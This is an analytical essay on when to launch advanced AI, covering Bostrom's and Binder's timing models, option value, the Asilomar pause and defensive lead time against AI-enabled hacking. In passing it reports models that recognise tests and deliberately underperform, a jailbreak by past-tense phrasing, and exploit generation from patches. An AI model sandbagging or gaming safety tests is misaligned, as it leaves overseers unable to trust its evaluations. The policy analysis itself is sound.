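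In Gan's model, the effect of slowing down depends heavily on whether safety research works. One rule reserves minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research. This cuts the share for making models more capable from 50 percent to 7.7 percent and stretches the 18 months to 30. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rise is fairly small because most of the added year comes early, while the models are still weak. Another rule, which requires the company to do its research with an older model, adds time near the end and raises the chance by 16.8 points. But if the safety research works, the first rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points across Gan's ten sets of assumptions about that research.

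Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so we can't narrow the range much yet. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. A regulator can detect large amounts of computing power and can tell whether a company is using it to train models or to serve customers. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and a company under pressure from rivals would have an incentive to label capabilities research as safety research.

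## How long to wait before a risky one-time step

Waiting before a risky one-time step improves the odds only while the risk of taking it falls faster than background risk builds up. How long that lasts depends mostly on whether ordinary deaths count as background risk.

### When to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, a successful launch ends all other dangers and a failed one kills everyone. The only aim is to reach a successful launch, so the years before it have no value.

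Let μ be the hazard rate of all other catastrophes, R₀ the launch risk today and λ the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. The chance that people survive for t years and then launch successfully is

W = e^(−μt) · (1 − R₀·e^(−λt)).

When the remaining launch risk is R, another year of waiting lowers it by about λR. The year also costs about μ(1 − R), because another catastrophe may come first, and this matters only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal at

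R* = μ / (μ + λ),

which is the remaining risk at which to launch.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent, and the launch risk reaches it after about 30 years. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 9 percent, and the launch risk reaches it after only 8 years.

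| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of success, background risk 0.1% | Chance of success, background risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 9% | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 3% | 95% | 80% |
| 30 | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | 94% | 55% |

With the low background risk, any wait between 20 and 60 years comes within about two points of the best result, so the exact date hardly matters. Misjudging the background risk matters far more. Someone who waits 30 years believing it is 0.1 percent, when it is really 1 percent, does worse than someone who launches at once.

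A high launch risk justifies waiting only if that risk is falling fast enough. If the launch risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year and the background risk is also 0.1 percent a year, waiting lowers the total risk only when the launch risk is above 50 percent, so a launch with a 20 percent risk should go ahead immediately. McAleese concluded that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, but this is true only if the AI risk is also falling fast enough.

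In Binder's model, it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous the technology, as long as the background risk never falls towards zero. This assumes that only the launch can end the background risk. The rule also accounts only for the near future, so following it can mean launching too soon. For example, waiting through a ten-year stall in safety research can be worthwhile if a breakthrough follows.

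### Why frightened actors launch sooner

The right background risk to use for humanity is the chance that something else destroys humanity. A government may care more about its own survival. If it fears a nuclear attack, it might put its own yearly risk at 1 percent when the risk to humanity is 0.1 percent. By the same rule, it would accept a 9 percent risk from launching instead of 1 percent, and the rest of the world would share the extra danger.

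Binder concluded from this that publishing a technique that makes a launch safer might increase the danger. Suppose a published technique cuts the launch risk from 15 to 5 percent. That is low enough for the frightened government to launch, but still too high for humanity as a whole. However, with a constant rate of safety progress, the government would have launched anyway about five years later, at a risk of 9 percent. Publishing the technique does harm only if somebody would have used those five years to persuade or stop the government.

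### Counting the people alive today

Each person also faces a background risk of dying from ordinary causes, which is much larger than 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach, and asks which launch date gives them the most years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will kill them, and a better surgeon may or may not arrive in time.

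He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

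(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall by a constant share each year. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year (one in 40) before the launch and at a rate m₁ of about 0.07 percent after it. They can expect the most years of life if the launch comes when the remaining risk is

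R* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

This is nearly the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary death as the background risk, but the best wait is much shorter. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months instead of 30 years, and the risk at launch is almost 19 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

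| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

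Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people who wait die of other causes while the launch risk barely falls. If it is very fast, most of the safety work is finished within a year or two. A long wait makes sense only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

These figures treat a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to one next year. Bostrom then adds other assumptions one by one. For a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best waiting times become:

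| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, and life ten times as good after launch | Launch at once | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
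| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the gain from a successful launch lies centuries away, while the danger of dying in a failed one is immediate. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life soon. With a starting risk of 50 percent and life twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent reduces the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

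A better life after the launch makes people more willing to hurry, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone facing an initial risk of 50 percent would wait about three and a half years to get the best possible chance of reaching it.

Risk aversion here means that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economics estimates of how people value longer lives. Including risk aversion lengthens the waits by a year or two.

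He concludes that these changes leave the general picture intact, with long waits only in special cases. This is fair when safety progress is fairly fast, but much less so when it is slow. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. By Bostrom's own formula, the same discount rate also lowers the 97 percent threshold to 44 percent. (He goes on to let the pace of safety progress vary and to add safety tests.)

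### The price of waiting

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a successful launch would soon end most deaths from disease and ageing, delaying it by a year could lead to up to that many more deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Counting deaths alone, a year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the launch's extinction risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

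On this count, waiting is well worth it if the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 2 points in the first year, yet the best wait in Bostrom's table is only 8 months. The difference arises because his model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, while the actual 62 million deaths a year are about 0.76 percent of the world's population. People with an average of 40 years left mostly die several decades from now, not at an even rate starting today. Using the actual death rate in his formula and allowing for the ageing of today's population gives a best wait of roughly ten years. His shortest waits are therefore too short even if only existing people count.

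Waiting also harms some people much more than others. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the formula gives a threshold of 48 percent for someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, so this person would gain from launching now even if the chance of killing everyone were just under 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the launch is supposed to bring, and gains almost nothing from hurrying this year. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

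Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. He rejects the view that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and that the young therefore have the stronger claim. That view would justify much longer waits, but he rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

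Old people may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, and he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### If future people count as well

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about people who do not exist yet. He estimated that our local group of galaxy clusters has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Even so, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and ten million years is only 1 percent of one billion.

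Like the Bostrom calculation that Thorstad criticized, this assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for a very long time. But waiting can be worthwhile even if that time is far shorter than a billion years. If a successful launch gave humanity only ten thousand more years, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about a century of delay, far more than any wait in the tables above.

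On this view, ordinary deaths during a delay are a real loss but hardly affect the best launch date. The relevant background risk is again the chance that humanity ends, so Binder's rule applies and the best wait is again decades. Most of the gap between 8 months and 30 years therefore comes from a disagreement about ethics, which further safety research would not help resolve.

Bostrom already noted in the 2003 paper that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit. In the new paper, he works out that half of the argument and leaves the other half for later, so the difference between the two papers is not simply a change of mind.

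### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom publishing an analysis based on one moral view and leaving the other half for later. He holds Bostrom responsible for what he chooses to publish first, even though Bostrom can say that he recommends no policy and has only followed that view to its conclusions. Häggström dreads Bostrom's paper reaching policymakers. He also objects that the analysis measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. The paper also doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks that unanimous consent may be too much to ask, but that anyone who launches superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people.

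The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that ordinary people want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they understand, and that counting life-years leaves most of this out. He added that in the comparison with surgery, the patient doesn't get a say.

Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his overall view but may deserve some weight. He added that philosophers often study one part of a complicated question at a time. An analysis of the risks can help a patient decide without making the decision for them. He agreed that an analysis of extinction risk should include a wish for the world not to end, which he had set aside.

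This answers the objection that Bostrom has the wrong moral theory, but not the objection that he has misdescribed the preferences of existing people, many of whom care about what happens after they die. How strongly they care is disputed. One commenter mentioned a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover centuries into the future. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on the present population.

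Even a modest concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, this concern delays the launch from year 9 to about year 20, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent.

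Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic pointed out that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could rebuild.

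Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also thought that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery with a few lucky survivors creates a terrible inequality. He is right about the 97 percent figure, but very high risks are still acceptable under the later models. In his basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32 percent. The distinction between killing and allowing may excuse a bystander, but it does less to excuse the people who decide to launch.

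The same critic wondered whether people who follow the model would ever launch. If they calculate today that they should wait three years, they might calculate next year, when a new set of people is alive, that they should wait another three. Steady safety progress prevents this, because the threshold stays fixed while the launch risk falls towards it. People could still procrastinate forever, which Bostrom counts among the dangers of a pause.

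Other commenters objected that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would favour a later launch. In the paper, he imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will soon fall by 90 percent. Most of them could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. Funding research on ageing is therefore a way to reduce deaths during a delay, and it should appeal to both sides.

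### More wealth or longer lives

Economists have studied the same trade-off with income as the main benefit. In Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner must decide when to switch off an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. This is a state risk, but the choice is similar because each further year brings a gain and a chance of losing everything.

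The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that both growth and risk end when the planner switches it off. Suppose also that raising today's consumption by 1 percent adds 0.01 units of well-being, and that a year of life today is worth 5 units. If doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar, the planner runs the AI for 50 years and accepts a 39 percent chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts that value by three quarters, the planner stops after 6 years and accepts a 6 percent chance.

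In the cautious case, even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year of life only from 5 to 6, so a planner offered that wealth in a single launch would refuse any extinction risk above 17 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a fuller model of AI takeover. With realistic risk aversion and an extinction risk that nobody can reduce to zero, the planner in that model would often prefer not to develop transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people) at all. This changes only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

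Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does, because an added century of life can be worth as much as the first, whereas extra money is worth less the more people already have. Jones also found that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI lowers death rates. In the cautious example, if the launch also extends the average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk rises from 17 to about 98 percent. The economic case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on life-extending medicine, and it is much weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would produce such medicine or expects other research to produce it anyway.

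## Waiting in order to learn

The models in the previous section assume that people know how risky a launch is and how fast the risk is falling. Usually they know neither. A delay can then be valuable because it gives them time to find out, even if the launch gets no safer in the meantime.

### The option to wait

Suppose a step gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2, and nobody can undo it. Taking it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so an ordinary comparison of expected gains and losses favours it. Suppose also that waiting loses 1 but reveals whether the step would gain or lose. The decision-maker then takes the step only if it would gain, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. If waiting reveals nothing, the decision-maker takes the same gamble later, and waiting is worth 2 − 1 = 1.

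The information is worth 6 because it avoids a loss of 30 one time in five. A bigger possible gain wouldn't make the information worth more, because the decision-maker collects the gain with or without it.

Economists first studied the value of waiting to learn in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness of uncertain value that nobody can restore once it is developed. If people may later learn what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

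Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea standard in business economics with their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's 1990 paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* has a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now yields an expected profit of $300 in present value. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first year's sales would be worth more than the protection against a low price.

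*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains the difference between two common measures of what waiting adds. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 7 − 1 = 6 in the first example. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net advantage of waiting over going now, which is 7 − 2 = 5.

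According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a firm should stop waiting and invest only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the new information. In the first example, that means going ahead at once if waiting costs more than 6. If the wait can be extended, the same test applies to each further year.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. People may die during a delay, and a company that loses its place to a rival may never get it back. These losses count against waiting, and if they are large enough, the option argument favours going ahead.

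The argument is also strongest for all-or-nothing steps. When the question is how much to do, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour doing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours doing less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one date to another. Launching a superintelligence is close to all-or-nothing, whereas a company can release an ordinary AI model to a few users first.

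### What a useful wait requires

Waiting is valuable in this way only if information arrives during the wait, the information can change the decision, and the decision-maker acts on it. The OECD makes the first point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis when it says that uncertainty and irreversibility alter the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

Let d be the chance that the wait exposes the danger if there is one, and h the chance that the decision-maker then holds back. In the first example, waiting is worth

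1 + 6·d·h.

Waiting is worth more than the 2 from going now only if d·h is above one sixth. If d and h are both 50 percent, waiting is worth 2.5. If both are 40 percent, it is worth slightly less than going now.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which make it harder for information to change the decision. In the example, the step is worth taking as long as the chance of the bad case is below 25 percent. It starts at 20 percent, so the bad news has to be convincing enough to push it past 25. Suppose the news comes from a test that is equally reliable in good and bad cases:

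| How often the test is right | Chance of the bad case after a failed test | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23% | 1 |
| 60% | 27% | 1.4 |
| 75% | 43% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 69% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 7 |

With the 55 percent test, the decision-maker should go ahead even after a failure, so the wait is wasted. The 60 percent test can change the decision, but not often enough to make up for the delay. The test has to be right about 64 percent of the time before waiting is better than going ahead now.

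Acting on bad news is difficult when rivals are close behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, notes that an AI company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. The news also has to reach the people who decide. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about safety problems that came up in training and how their models did on internal tests. A government that imposes a pause could therefore learn very little during it, even if the companies learn a great deal.

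### Dangers that appear only in use

A common objection to waiting is that some dangers can't be studied until the technology exists. If so, postponing the technology also postpones the information, and the wait is worth 1 instead of 7.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a broader form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice is close to Arrow and Fisher's, which was to protect the choices that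 remain open.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. "Waiting" here means holding back on regulation while companies keep building and releasing models. That is nearly the opposite of delaying the technology, so the option argument doesn't automatically support it. The argument is a reason to postpone whichever step is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though perhaps slowly, but a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) can't recall the copies.

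Good evidence supports the objection that some harms appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than models without that training, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks. In another case, researchers got around a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Longer testing before release would probably have caught some of this, but nobody can think of every use in advance.

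The objection is much stronger against delaying development than against delaying release. A company that withholds a finished model can still study it, and safety research may go faster once the real system exists. Until the model is built, the company can study only weaker ones, and developers can't always predict what new behaviour a stronger one will have. For most present risks, the dangerous step is the release, and a small release to selected users can produce much of the missing evidence. Building a superintelligent system and running it inside the company may already be the dangerous step, in which case there may be no safe way to get the most important information.

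Having the system available to study doesn't guarantee that people learn the truth about it either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. For such models, d could stay low however long people wait.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with the dilemma by separating risks to prepare for early from risks that can wait. The company considers it unacceptable to wait for conclusive evidence of severe harms, because that evidence might be the catastrophe itself. It therefore prepares for some of these harms early and accepts that part of the work may turn out to be unnecessary. It defers other risks until it knows more about the capabilities behind them. Deferral depends on AI progressing without large, sudden jumps, which would leave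 little time between the first evidence and the danger. The company expects progress to be gradual in this sense if investment in computing power and research grows smoothly.

Another partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which measure. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes frameworks in which new signs of danger lead to specific safeguards, and others in which the developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it. If the evidence never comes, as can happen when tests are poor, the first kind allows the release and the second stops it.

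### A launch date that depends on tests

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also models a decision-maker who learns from safety tests. Nobody knows the launch risk when the system first becomes available, and it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later.

The developers run a test each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by 20 percent. A system with remaining risk r fails the test with probability r. After each result, the decision-maker updates the odds of the seven cases and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

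By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. A fixed pause would be too long for a safe system and too short for a dangerous one. In Bostrom's results, testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The expected delay is usually short, though it is longer if the system was very dangerous to begin with.

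The overall gain from testing looks small in percentage terms, partly, Bostrom says, because his tests are infrequent and insensitive. He says they can separate clearly terrible systems from the rest but usually can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If safety work continues between tests, his formulas give a system with a 10 percent risk at the first test a 71 percent chance of passing five tests in a row. The chance is 48 percent for a system that starts at 20 percent and 1.4 percent for one that starts at 80 percent. Five passes are therefore good evidence that a system didn't start at 80 percent, but they hardly show whether it started at 10 or 20 percent, even though the difference between a 10 and a 20 percent risk of extinction is 820 million expected deaths.

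Real tests could be less informative than those in the model, where results are independent and a dangerous system is therefore very unlikely to pass five times. If a system recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, five passes may be hardly better evidence than one. The model's failure rate also equals the real risk, whereas developers can't stage a real catastrophe and have to test for something milder that they hope is correlated with it. These problems are reasons to trust passes less, but a failure is still informative, because a system has little reason to fake one that would delay its own launch.

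Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results affect the launch. This factor is h in the earlier formula, which his model sets to 1.

### The recombinant-DNA pause

The best-known pause for learning took place in biology. In the early 1970s, researchers found ways to join genes from different species, which became known as recombinant DNA technology. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague objected in 1971. Some reassuring evidence already existed. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and participants at a January 1973 meeting found no sign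 that this had changed the recipients' cancer rates.

By then the technique was becoming much easier, and on 18 July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists worldwide to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The pause was voluntary, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed it.

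The pause lasted just over seven months. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, and on the last morning they voted that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for the pause. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and published full guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or weakened organisms that couldn't survive outside them, and researchers still had to defer the most dangerous experiments.

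Scientists learned little about the hazards during those seven months. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981, points out that the forbidden experiments were the ones that could have provided the answers. Philippe Kourilsky, who voted against the statement, wondered how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and taking at least a little risk. The pause did produce agreement on precautions and a design for a safer virus to carry genes, which one group of scientists worked out on paper overnight after a session on weakened organisms.

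Scientists learned more after the pause than during it. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. A working group had already made similar calculations for Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for participants to think them through. They might have learned as much from a few quiet months studying the existing evidence as from a longer ban.

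The NIH didn't substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, but after that it revised them about every three months. By about 1982, only a few controls remained, and local institutions handled them. In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the main problem was the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, more than their strictness. Without one, a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. The fear of entrenching a bad rule was therefore justified here, though the rule lasted years rather than decades.

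People still disagree about whether the pause was a mistake. The technique turned out to have no unique dangers, and by 1980 some of Asilomar's organisers were asking for the remaining rules to become voluntary. Walters replies that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. That is a reasonable defence, because waiting can be sensible even when the alarm will probably prove false. In the first example, waiting is clearly the right choice, yet four times out of five the decision-maker finds nothing wrong and ends up 1 worse off than if they had gone ahead at once.

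Critics at the time also objected to who made the decision. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, asked the conference to continue the pause until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the request. Walters concedes that the guest list was narrow but thinks raising the alarm openly increased public trust. Fredrickson's account fits this view less well, because years of angry hearings and local disputes followed.

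Historians also disagree about how much new evidence explains the later relaxation of the rules. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), attributes much of it to pressure from scientists and from a new industry worried about foreign competition. The Falmouth conclusion was also narrow, covering only one strain of one bacterium. If Wright is correct, the NIH might have relaxed the rules on much the same schedule even with weaker evidence, and the good outcome was partly luck.

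## How much lead time defences need

A delay can also give people time to protect themselves. Whether that time is enough depends on when attackers obtain the dangerous capability and when defences are in place.

### The unprotected period

Suppose a company builds the first AI model that can break into hospital networks. Attackers obtain a similar model after a gap of G months. Defenders start work on the day the capability appears and need L months to put protection in place, which is the defensive lead time. The unprotected period, when attackers have the capability and hospitals have no protection, lasts

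L − G

months, or zero if the defenders finish first. With a gap of 6 months and a defensive lead time of 18, it lasts 12 months. Keeping the capability from attackers for another 6 months halves it, and a 12-month delay removes it. Further delay adds nothing.

A delay helps only if defenders use the extra months. If the company builds the model a year later and defenders also start a year later, the unprotected period is still 12 months. Shortening the lead time defences need by 6 months does as much good as a 6-month delay, and a rival can't undo it by releasing its own model.

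### From the first warning to the last user

The lead time for a single defence is the total time it takes to notice the danger, design the defence, produce it, distribute it and get users to adopt it. Suppose this is 18 months, with 1 month for noticing the danger, 2 for design, 1 for production, 2 for distribution and 12 for adoption. Halving the adoption time would save six months, compared with one month for halving the design time.

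The slowest stage matters even more when many repairs have to pass through it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models discovered software flaws as a queue awaiting repair. If a team can repair 10 flaws a month and 8 arrive, the average flaw is fixed half a month after joining the queue. If 9.5 arrive, the average rises to two months, and if 10 or more arrive, the backlog grows forever. Finding flaws faster doesn't help a team in that position. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, several software maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

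In one version of the model, attackers also attract more attackers for as long as a flaw stays open. The average number of attacks per flaw is then finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare capacity for repairs. Above that limit, the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite, unless attackers eventually lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI improves attack and defence by the same factor and the defenders still fall behind, because attackers now multiply faster than defenders can find flaws.

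Distributing a repair can be dangerous too, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that an open-weight model could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The danger lasts until the last users adopt a defence. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security updates. Only 32 percent of British businesses, for example, had a policy of installing these updates within two weeks. Spending little on security used to be fairly safe for such firms, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these firms become worth attacking.

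### Counting attacks

Since protection spreads gradually, a single completion date can mislead. Let C(t) be the share of users who have protection at time t, and a the number of attacks per month if nobody had any. The total number of attacks is then

∫ a · (1 − C(t)) dt,

counted from the date when attackers obtain the capability. Delaying that date by a month prevents roughly a month of attacks on the users who are still unprotected at that point.

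Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, and attackers would hit 10 a month if none had protection. A defence becomes available after 6 months. From then on, the number of hospitals still waiting to install it halves every 6 months, except that 5 percent never install it. Half the hospitals have protection after about a year, but it takes more than two and a half years to reach nine in ten. The number of attacks in the first five years depends on when attackers obtain the capability:

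| Attackers obtain the capability | Attacks in five years | Attacks on hospitals that never install the defence |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 169 | 30 |
| After 6 months | 109 | 27 |
| After 12 months | 65 | 24 |
| After 18 months | 41 | 21 |
| After 30 months | 20 | 15 |

The first six months of delay prevent 60 attacks, but the twelve months after month 18 prevent only 21. By then, a growing share of the attacks falls on hospitals that will never have protection. Delay only postpones the attacks on these hospitals, and their count falls only because the table stops at five years. The example also assumes that attackers don't turn to unprotected hospitals as the others become harder to attack. If they do, the late months of delay are worth more, but the total number of attacks is also higher.

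### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't indefinitely prevent a dangerous capability from spreading.

Her argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. Training these costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it, and a government can realistically watch them. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and *Societal Adaptation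 to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The price of using a model at a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

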